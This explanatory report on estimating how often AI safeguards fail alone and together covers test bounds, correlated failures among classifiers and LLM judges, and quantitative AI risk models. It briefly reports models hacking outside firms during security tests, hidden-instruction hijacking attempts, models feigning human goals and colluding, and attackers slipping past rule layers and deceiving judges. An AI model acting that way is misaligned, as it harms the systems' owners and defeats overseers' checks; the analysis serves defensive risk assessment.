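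Policies and audits have no term of their own in the equation, but they can keep other barriers working. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) calls this kind of influence on a barrier a "performance shaping factor".

An analyst could estimate an audit's value by comparing how often the barriers it supports fail with and without it. If the rule-based check misses 10% of destructive errors with regular audits and would miss 30% without them, the audits prevent 40 errors a year. The 10% is measured, but the 30% is a guess about what would happen without audits. Adding the audit as another factor in the multiplication would count its effect twice, because the 10% already includes it.

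### What can a clean test prove?

Sometimes testers find no failures at all. Suppose a barrier has an unknown failure probability p and passes n independent tests. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a barrier passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.001, because a barrier that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. To support a claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

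The independence condition is hard to meet. The announcement about auto mode describes an evaluation in which Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried to hijack three Claude models running in that mode with instructions hidden in material they read. None of the 720 attacks succeeded. Taking n as 720 gives an upper bound of 0.4%. But the attacks consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and ten runs of one scenario may largely repeat the same test. If they do, n is closer to 72 and the bound is about 4%.

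The clean record is also very weak evidence about the classifier. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attacks would produce no successes about half the time. The test mostly measured the models, so it can't be used to estimate the failure probability of the classifier, which is supposed to act when the model has failed.

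The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Three thousand tests without a failure are weak evidence about requests in Welsh if the tests were in English, or about next year's attacks if the tests used last year's. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on expert assessment for its claim that the test requests represent real ones.

Testing alone cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low. By the same formula, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers claim rates that low, but they rely mainly on understanding how the system works. AI developers lack a comparable understanding of their models, so they must rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, "deliver very low confidence".

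### Using expert judgement when data are scarce

Analysts who have no usable record of failures can ask experts to estimate the probability. In a structured procedure, several experts answer separately, so that the most senior one doesn't sway the others. Each gives a low, a middle and a high value, with reasons. They then compare reasons and revise their estimates, which the analyst combines. In some procedures, the analyst also tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those whose ranges contain the right answer as often as they said they would.

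*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) suggests that expert elicitation may be necessary where historical data are sparse or absent, particularly for rare and severe risks. It adds that researchers have hardly explored the proper use and limits of elicitation for the most advanced AI. Checking experts' estimates against known answers is likely to work least well for rare and severe risks, because hardly any of the answers are known.

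Another way to fill the gap is to borrow figures from similar systems. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to three layers of protection on a caregiving robot. It bases the first figure on a safeguard for web agents that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in a benchmark. The paper says its figures are illustrative and not meant to certify a real robot, but a reader who saw only the 0.95 in a summary table would not know that.

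A range represents uncertainty better than a single guess, provided that the analyst uses all of it. Suppose experts think the failure probability of the invented company's access control is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The middle value gives an expected loss from theft of $1 million a year, while the average, 0.037, gives $3.7 million. Almost all of the $3.7 million comes from the most pessimistic value, so an analyst who uses only the middle one underestimates the expected loss by $2.7 million a year.

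Order-of-magnitude bands are cruder, but an expert who can't defend 0.004 may be comfortable with "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000". The uncertainty grows quickly when the analyst multiplies bands. For two barriers in that band, the result is a joint failure probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Using point estimates that the expert can't defend would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Does one scale make unlike safeguards comparable?

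There are good reasons to convert everything into probabilities anyway. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that expressing confidence in a safety claim as a probability would help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work. The invented company could not have discovered that access control mattered more than its classifier if it had measured access control in hours and the classifier in missed requests. Even without estimating probabilities, the company would still have to judge how much each safeguard matters when dividing its budget between them.

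Probabilities on a common scale can still rest on evidence of different quality. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is judged to be from how confident anyone can be in that judgement. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability of 0.001, but there is a 5% chance that the tests were unrepresentative and the barrier fails half the time. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.026. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the tests, so another 3,000 of the same kind would barely change it.

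New evidence can also change two identical probabilities by very different amounts. Suppose a classifier has failed 10 times in 1,000 realistic tests, and experts put the failure probability of a new identity check at 0.01, with about as much confidence as ten observations would justify. Each safeguard then faces ten real attempts and fails once. The classifier's estimate rises from 0.01 to 11/1,010, or about 0.011. The identity check's estimate, which is equivalent to 0.1 failures in 10 attempts, rises to 1.1/20, or 0.055. The company should have spent its next testing budget on the identity check, but a table of failure probabilities would have shown no difference between the two.

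## When do unlike safeguards fail together?

The failure rates of two safeguards don't determine how often both fail together. Suppose refusal training fails to stop 5% of harmful requests and a classifier fails to stop 2%. If they fail independently, 0.1% of harmful requests get past both. If the model also fails to refuse every request that the classifier misses, 2% get past both.

The invented company avoided this problem because its 2% was the classifier's failure rate on requests that had already got past refusal training. A developer who tests each safeguard separately knows only each one's overall failure rate, and must still measure or guess how often both fail on the same request.

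### How failures become connected

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards. Safeguards that work in completely different ways can still share:

- a model, if the developer built the classifier from the same base model as the assistant and both understand a rare language badly;
- an input, if monitoring software and human reviewers both rely on a log that the agent itself writes;
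- a supplier, such as the cloud company that hosts both the classifier and the access controls;
- an operator, such as an engineer who sets the classifier's threshold and also maintains the list of forbidden commands;
- a budget, if one round of cuts lengthens the queue for human review and delays the next update of the classifier.

A possible case of a shared supplier emerged in 2026, when Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests by the same firm, Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

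The company's usage policy is a shared cause of failure that is easy to overlook. Developers train the model to refuse what the policy forbids, train the classifier on examples of the same things, and give the policy to human reviewers as instructions. If the policy omits a kind of harm, all three safeguards can work as intended and still let it through.

Two safeguards that share no parts can also fail together, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and 10% are hard. Refusal training misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones, which averages 5%. The classifier misses 0.5% of the easy ones and 15.5% of the hard ones, which averages 2%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 0.64% of harmful requests, almost all of them hard, get past both. That is more than six times the 0.1% that multiplying the averages gives.

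Unlike safeguards sometimes fail together because one relies on another. A company might relax its classifier for verified biologists, who have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. Someone who steals a biologist's account then defeats both the user verification and the classifier. In a fault tree, the stolen account appears under both safeguards and is a minimal cut set by itself. People can also make safeguards dependent without any technical link. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a person who reads a model's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently.

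These connections need different remedies. Moving the classifier to another cloud company removes a shared supplier but doesn't help with requests that are hard for both safeguards. Reviewers can form their own view before seeing the classifier's result, but that won't help if the policy they apply has a gap.

### Calculating the joint failure probability

The simplest way to include a common cause is to give it its own probability. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that a common cause defeats both barriers from the chance that they fail independently when it is absent:

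joint failure probability = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the probability of the common cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' failure probabilities without it. If c is 0.001, q₁ is 0.05 and q₂ is 0.02, the joint failure probability is about 0.002, half of which comes from the common cause.

Adding more barriers does little about the common cause. A third barrier that independently misses 1 in 10 would reduce the joint probability from 0.002 to 0.0011, and a fourth like it would reduce it to 0.00101. An analyst who left out the common cause would estimate 0.00001 for all four, about a hundred times too low. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails on generative AI, proves more generally that adding layers can't bring the certified joint failure probability below the probability of a cause that defeats them all.

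Reliability engineers often express the size of the common cause as a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the others. For two identical components that each fail with probability p:

joint failure probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.02 and β is 0.1, the joint probability is about 0.0023, compared with 0.0004 if the safeguards failed independently. A common cause behind one failure in ten therefore makes joint failure almost six times as likely.

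The beta factor suits two copies of the same valve better than refusal training and a classifier. When the failure rates differ, the analyst has to decide which one to multiply by β. With β = 0.1, using the classifier's 2% gives about 3 harmful events per 1,000 requests, while using refusal training's 5% gives about 6.

The correlation of two failures, written φ, avoids that choice. It is zero if the barriers fail independently and positive if they fail together more often than chance would predict. It covers every reason for failing together, including shared difficulty. If p₁ and p₂ are the overall failure rates:

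joint failure probability = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two barriers fail with probabilities 0.05 and 0.02, a correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises the joint failure probability from 0.001, its value under independence, to about 0.010. The increase of about 0.009 is the correlation multiplied by the product of the two standard deviations, which is about 0.0305. The joint probability can't exceed 0.02, because both barriers can't fail together more often than the better one fails.

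| Assumption | Joint failure probability | Harmful events per 1,000 requests | Classifier's miss rate after refusal training fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.001 | 1 | 2% |
| Common cause behind a tenth of the classifier's failures | 0.003 | 3 | 6% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.010 | 10 | 20% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.020 | 20 | 40% |

A correlation of 0.3 is about half the maximum for this pair, which is 0.62. Two failures can have a correlation of 1 only if their rates are equal. At 0.3, the company should expect ten times as many harmful events as it would by multiplying its two measured failure rates, even though both rates are correct.

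The last column of the table gives the figure that belongs in an event tree, where the classifier comes after refusal training. A developer could truthfully report that its classifier catches 98% of harmful requests even if it catches only 80% of those that get past refusal training.

This increase applies only to safeguards on the same pathway, since connected failures on different pathways leave the average unchanged.

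### Knight and Leveson's programmers

In the 1980s, software engineers debated whether programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all of them and takes the majority answer. Because the teams worked separately, proponents hoped that two programs would almost never be wrong at once.

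Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that if some inputs are difficult for everyone, even programs written in complete isolation will tend to fail on the same ones. The probability that two programs both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulties, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. The earlier example of easy and hard requests is a case of their model, with a covariance of about 0.0054.

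In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in particular geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

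In Littlewood and Miller's 1989 model, programs written by two teams using different methods can fail together less often than independent programs would. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, making the covariance between the two teams' difficulties negative.

The same could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose half of all harmful requests are disguised as fiction and half are hidden in computer code. Refusal training misses 9% of the fiction and 1% of the code, while the classifier misses 0.4% of the fiction and 3.6% of the code. The overall miss rates are still 5% and 2%, but only 0.036% of requests get past both, about a third of the rate expected if the failures were independent. A developer who wants this benefit has to know which requests each safeguard is likely to miss, because two different methods may just as easily have the same weak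 point.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. Of the 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language they used, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Over a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they occurred across programming languages and across agents from different companies.

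Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group of three would have been less than one, so an analyst who multiplied the failure rates would have exaggerated the benefit of redundancy by a factor of hundreds.

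### Rules and model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among five safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One was a set of 174 rules that match dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. The test contained 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

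| Pair | Missed separately | Missed together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rule layer was slightly less accurate than the second judge, but it worked much better in combination with the first judge. The first judge and the rule layer together missed 7 dangerous actions, while the two judges together missed 29.

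Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers. The calculation asks how many independent layers, each with the typical miss rate of the layers in the group, would produce the joint miss rate that the test found:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. If two layers each miss 1 in 10 cases and both miss the same 1 in 100, they count as two layers. If both miss the same 1 in 20, they count as about 1.3 layers.

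When referrals to a person counted as misses, any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth 1.65. The rule layer and any one judge together were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. The median correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, tested on two of the three sets of actions, were equivalent to only 1.26 layers. Yang could not establish why the judges failed together. Between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how difficulty was scored, came from actions that were also hard for other safeguards. The rest might come from something the judges share, or from difficulty the scoring did not capture.

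The good result for the rule layer is also less secure than it looks, because there were only seven joint failures and a formal test, with limits Yang had set in advance, failed to show independence. Yang concludes that the data show no detectable connection between the rule layer and the judges, but that "independence was not established".

### How the answer changes with the test

The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions on each of two test sets, but its developers had used those sets to tune or patch it. On a third set, mostly about cloud computing and software infrastructure, it missed 53%. Even if its failures were completely independent of a judge's, it would still let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

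The count of equivalent layers is hard to interpret when two safeguards have very different miss rates, because it is well above 1 even if their failures overlap as much as possible. On the third set, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored between 1.75 and 2.05, but the lowest possible scores for those pairs were between 1.54 and 1.73. A reader who saw only a score of 1.75 could easily mistake it for near-independence.

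All three sets came from the project that built the rule layer, so Yang also tested the safeguards on 558 risky commands that another team had collected. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the three judges in this test missed between 60% and 73%. For pairs that included the rule layer, the overlap in misses fell to about midway between independence and complete overlap, and much of it tracked the difficulty of the commands. The misses still overlapped more for pairs of judges.

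Improving one safeguard did not necessarily improve the group. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every group of three judges already caught the additional actions. A company with three judges that measured only the rule layer would have reported a 20% improvement despite gaining no protection.

None of these tests included an attacker who studied the safeguards and adapted to them. The correlations describe only the actions in the test sets. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that no rule matches and then concentrate on deceiving the judge.

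The results also depend on how the analyst scores referrals. OpenAI's judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, while the other judges referred between 2 and 17. Yang's test had no person to receive them, so Yang calculated everything twice, first counting a referral as a catch and then as a failure to stop the action. The change reversed what Yang counts as five conclusions:

- The OpenAI judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, which turned it from the most accurate judge into an ordinary one.
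- Its failures went from being the least correlated with the other judges' to being about as correlated as the rest.
- The number of extra dangerous actions it caught when added to the other three judges fell from 21 to 13.
- The apparent advantage of combining judges from different companies fell by half.
- The number of comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges rose from 6 of 12 to all 12.

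The last two are changes of degree more than reversals, but the first could easily change which judge a company buys. How to score a referral depends on what the person receiving it does. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones. If the people receiving these 47 referrals did as badly, they would let about 40 through. The OpenAI judge's effective miss rate would then be 8.6%, far higher than if every referral counted as a catch.

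### A comparison of alignment techniques

Yang's safeguards all check actions as they happen. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques, ways of training or designing an AI system not to cause harm. They give the standard argument for using several. Ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together only 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if their failures were perfectly correlated.

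They consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many others;
- judging whether a task was done well is about as hard as doing it;
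- the model applies the lessons of its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Dung and Mai then judge whether each condition would be a problem for each of seven techniques. The counts below come from their summary table.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
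| Learning from AI feedback | Another model gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
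| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques have almost the same weaknesses. All five conditions that could defeat learning from human feedback could also defeat learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than one would expect from three techniques. Dangerous generalisation in new situations could defeat all seven techniques except Scientist AI.

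Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two techniques have largely different weaknesses. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending to share human goals, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on a human judge who can evaluate the answers. But according to their table, dangerous generalisation could still defeat both.

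This judgement is theoretical. Dung and Mai ran no experiments and call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries in their table also conflict with their text. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from 2 to 4. They also describe representation engineering as not prone to dangerous generalisation in one passage, but as prone to it in the table and an earlier passage.

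To estimate a beta factor or a correlation from a table of this kind, even a perfectly accurate one, an analyst would also need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under that condition. Two techniques that share five very unlikely failure conditions could fail together less often than two that share a single likely one. The table is more useful as a list of common causes to investigate before anyone multiplies failure probabilities.

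### What does a difference in mechanism show?

There is good reason to expect fewer joint failures when safeguards work by different mechanisms. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that protection channels differ in what they measure, their technology, their signal path and their power source. Each difference removes a possible common cause of failure. Yang's rule layer differs from a language model in several of these ways, and on most of the tests it was much less closely connected to the judges than the judges were to one another.

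But different mechanisms can still fail together. Yang describes an earlier study by Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, which tested seven defences against attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests. The defences included text filters, a safety classifier and probes that read the model's internal activity. The correlation between failures ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs the study could measure. All seven defences protected the same model from the same attacker, who adapted to them, so Yang's lower figures for the rule layer may partly reflect an easier test.

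Organisational separation is even weaker evidence. Ghanem observes that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same model, or train their own models on the same public data. An auditor who checked only that different companies supplied the safeguards would miss this.

The most direct evidence comes from testing the safeguards together. Yang recommends choosing safeguards with different mechanisms and then measuring them as a group. To test refusal training and a classifier, the developer can send the model 1,000 harmful requests and run the classifier only on its answers to the requests it doesn't refuse. If the model failed to refuse 5% of the requests, the classifier would check about 50 answers. It would miss about one if the failures were independent and about ten if their correlation were 0.3, so even a test this small could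 reveal a strong correlation. The test could not rule out a weaker one, because a single miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 9%, more than four times the rate expected under independence.

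## How do published AI risk models represent safeguards?

Published AI risk models describe attackers in much more detail than safeguards. In one of the most detailed efforts, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In all nine models, the attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so the developer's safeguards have no effect on the result.

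Four other works leave some room for safeguards:

- Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same method to compare the risk thresholds of different AI companies.
- Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, extend PRA to the whole range of harms from an AI system and express likelihood in broad bands.
- *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities.
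- The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues estimates how many attackers would give up because safeguards make misuse take longer.

| Model | What starts a pathway | Where the developer's safeguards enter | Tied to particular pathways? | Dependence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cyber models | An attacker's attempt | Nowhere | No | Each attack step depends on the one before | Range of expected losses a year |
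| Threshold comparison | An attacker's attempt | A multiplier for how the developer releases the model | The multiplier can vary by pathway | Neglects correlation between steps | Expected loss that AI adds each year |
| PRA for AI | A feature of the AI system, such as a capability | No separate term in the likelihood formula | Only through the estimates for each pathway | Each probability depends on the one before | Risk levels on a report card |
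| Bayesian network proposal | Any variable in the network | As nodes, if the analyst adds them | Through the links the analyst draws | Links between nodes | Probability of crossing a risk threshold |
| Misuse safety case | An attempt at misuse | The extra time an attacker needs | Misuse only | Testers face most of the safeguards together | Expected harm a year |

### Six steps from an attack to an annual loss

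The method in the first row has six steps. One of the nine cyber models, of a ransomware attack on a small company, illustrates them.

1. The analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they picked nine that were realistic and common or that AI seemed likely to make worse. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
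2. They break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They then divide the probability into steps, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. They estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This baseline comes from incident data and case studies, and an expert reviews it. As a check on the reviewing, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
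4. They choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The cyber models use two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, which consists of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which consists of real software vulnerabilities.
5. They ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts estimate, discuss and revise as in other structured procedures, and also state how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The ransomware model required 50 such estimates from each expert in each round.
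6. They combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from an expert's range, works out the annual loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty.

For each draw, the calculation is:

expected loss a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts per group, a 6% success rate and $220,000 per success, the expected loss becomes $39.6 million. Each increase is 25% or less, but together they almost double the loss.

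### What the nine cyber models found

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose the most for amateur phishing. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increases across the scenarios, which suggests that AI helps attackers increase both the number and the quality of their attacks.

Most of these results depend on estimates by an AI model. Nine human experts worked on the small-company ransomware scenario, but for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts. They also used the model on the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the total increase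 in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

In two scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers used AI. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It was also partly a side effect of how they expressed uncertainty, since their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline.

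This matters because the model turns a range for a quantity into an average with the formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with an average of about 23. An estimator then judges that AI would raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16 and an average of 12. The most likely number has risen by a fifth, but the average, and with it the modelled risk, has fallen by almost half.

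In the same way, a safeguard could appear more effective than it is. If experts give a wide range skewed toward high values for attacks without the safeguard, and a narrow, symmetric range for attacks with it, the expected loss will fall even if they think the safeguard does very little. An analyst can check for this by comparing the experts' best guesses with and without the safeguard, as well as the averages.

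Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They regard the results as illustrations and hope that publishing specific figures will help experts see where they disagree.

### Putting the safeguards back

The cyber risk models include victims' defences only implicitly. An expert who estimates the chance that an attacker gets into a company's network has to consider its firewalls and staff training. The models leave out anything the AI developer does to stop attackers from using the AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people can still use prompts to bypass the safety training of even the most advanced AI models, so determined attackers can access most of their capabilities.

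They suggest that future versions could add a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the increase in loss caused by AI. In the invented ransomware example, the loss is $20 million without AI and $39.6 million with it. If a quarter of attackers get access and the rest attack without AI, the loss is $20 million plus a quarter of $19.6 million, or $24.9 million. Multiplying the whole $39.6 million by a quarter would give $9.9 million, which wrongly implies that the AI company's safeguards prevented about half of the losses that occur without AI.

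A single access factor also assumes that the safeguards block either every kind of request or none. A classifier may block requests for malware but allow a request for a phishing email to an accounts department, because nothing in the email looks dangerous. An analyst could represent this difference by giving each attack step its own access factor. The malware classifier would then make it harder to run malicious code on the victim's computers but would not affect the phishing step.

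Murray and colleagues' method can represent both redundant and non-redundant safeguards. They join steps with AND when an attacker must complete all of them. The defences on those steps are redundant, since stopping any one step stops the attack. They join routes with OR when an attacker can try several, and the defences on different routes are non-redundant. For example, if one route into a network works 30% of the time, another works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who can try both gets in 44% of the time. Closing the first route completely still leaves a 20% chance. Murray and colleagues also include a CHOICE gate for attackers who can try only one route, for instance because a failed attempt would expose them.

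The gates omit routes that nobody has listed. Engineers usually add a small "leak" probability for these, which serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero to keep the model simple. This is optimistic for safeguards, because closing every listed route would reduce the estimated risk to zero.

### One multiplier for the way a model is released

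Anterola and colleagues include a term for safeguards so that outsiders can compare thresholds across companies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what a model can do, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other. Anterola and colleagues translate both into expected harm per year.

Their calculation multiplies the harm from AI-assisted attacks by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's service and lower if only approved customers have access. It can be above 1 if anyone can download the model, since people can then copy it and remove its safety training. In the cyber formula, the multiplier applies only to the attacks that AI adds, so it doesn't wrongly lower the estimate of crime that would happen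 without AI.

The multiplier can decide whether a model stays below a threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk partly as damage of more than $1 billion. Suppose a company adopted $1 billion a year as its limit, and its new model would add $4 billion a year in cyber losses if the public could use it. Restricting the model to approved customers would meet the limit if the multiplier were 0.25 or less. If the true multiplier were 0.5, the model would add $2 billion. (Anterola and colleagues point out that the California figure concerns a single incident, so it is not directly comparable with an annual total.)

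They chose the multiplier's values as illustrations and acknowledge that this part of the calculation has the weakest evidence. Experience after release may not help much either. They put the baseline cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central figure, too little to notice in the yearly totals. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to propose any number.

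The multiplier can take a different value for each pathway, so it could represent a safeguard that works against one kind of attack but not another. But it combines customer checks, refusal training and monitoring into one figure, so an auditor could not use it to work out what would happen if the company dropped one of these safeguards.

### Broader coverage with coarser numbers

A company that assessed only the nine cyber scenarios would learn nothing about an agent that deletes its customers' files. Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover the whole range of hazards. Instead of starting from familiar attacks, their framework works through four categories:

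- capabilities, such as writing software;
- domain knowledge, such as virology;
- affordances, which are the tools and access that the system has, such as a connection to the internet;
- impact domains, the parts of the world that could suffer harm.

For each item, the analyst considers what harm could result if the system does the task well and if it does it badly. The analyst then traces pathways forwards from the system's features to harms in society, and backwards from the harms to the features that would make them possible. Murray and colleagues observe that this may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

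The framework suits some safeguards better than others. Cutting an agent off from the internet removes an affordance, so the analyst can go through the pathways and find every one that needed it. A classifier that misses 2% of dangerous requests leaves the system's features as they were, and has to appear in the estimate of likelihood. Murray and colleagues give the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for that estimate:

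P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The formula has no separate term for safeguards. Customer checks presumably reduce the second probability, but a classifier could belong in either the second or the third, depending on whether a blocked request counts as misuse. Two analysts could place it differently and still get the same total, and an analyst who credited it in both places would count it twice. The formula also fits poorly when an agent accidentally deletes files, because no misuse is involved. Adding a probability for each safeguard, and noting which pathways it acts on, would solve most of these problems.

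Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude because they doubt that anyone can justify precise probabilities for events without precedent. The analyst assigns each scenario a likelihood band and a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and looks up the combination in a matrix with ten levels of risk. A report card then collects the results and the reasons for them.

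The probability bands in a risk matrix reflect how little the analyst knows, but they can hide what a safeguard achieves. If each band covers a factor of ten and the estimates are spread evenly within it on a logarithmic scale, a safeguard that halves the probability of harm moves only about 30% of scenarios into the band below. The rest show no change, which could discourage a developer from making improvements that are worth the money.

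### How do the models handle connected failures?

In the cyber models, experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the attacker has succeeded at the previous step. This gives the right answer if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. If an expert considers only the previous step, the estimate can be very wrong.

Suppose half of attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 50%, so treating ten steps as independent gives the attack about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The true chance is about 17%, nearly all of it from the skilled half. Assuming that each step depends only on the outcome of the previous one gives about 8%. The error in the published models should be smaller, because each scenario specifies the attackers' skill level, but attackers within one level still differ.

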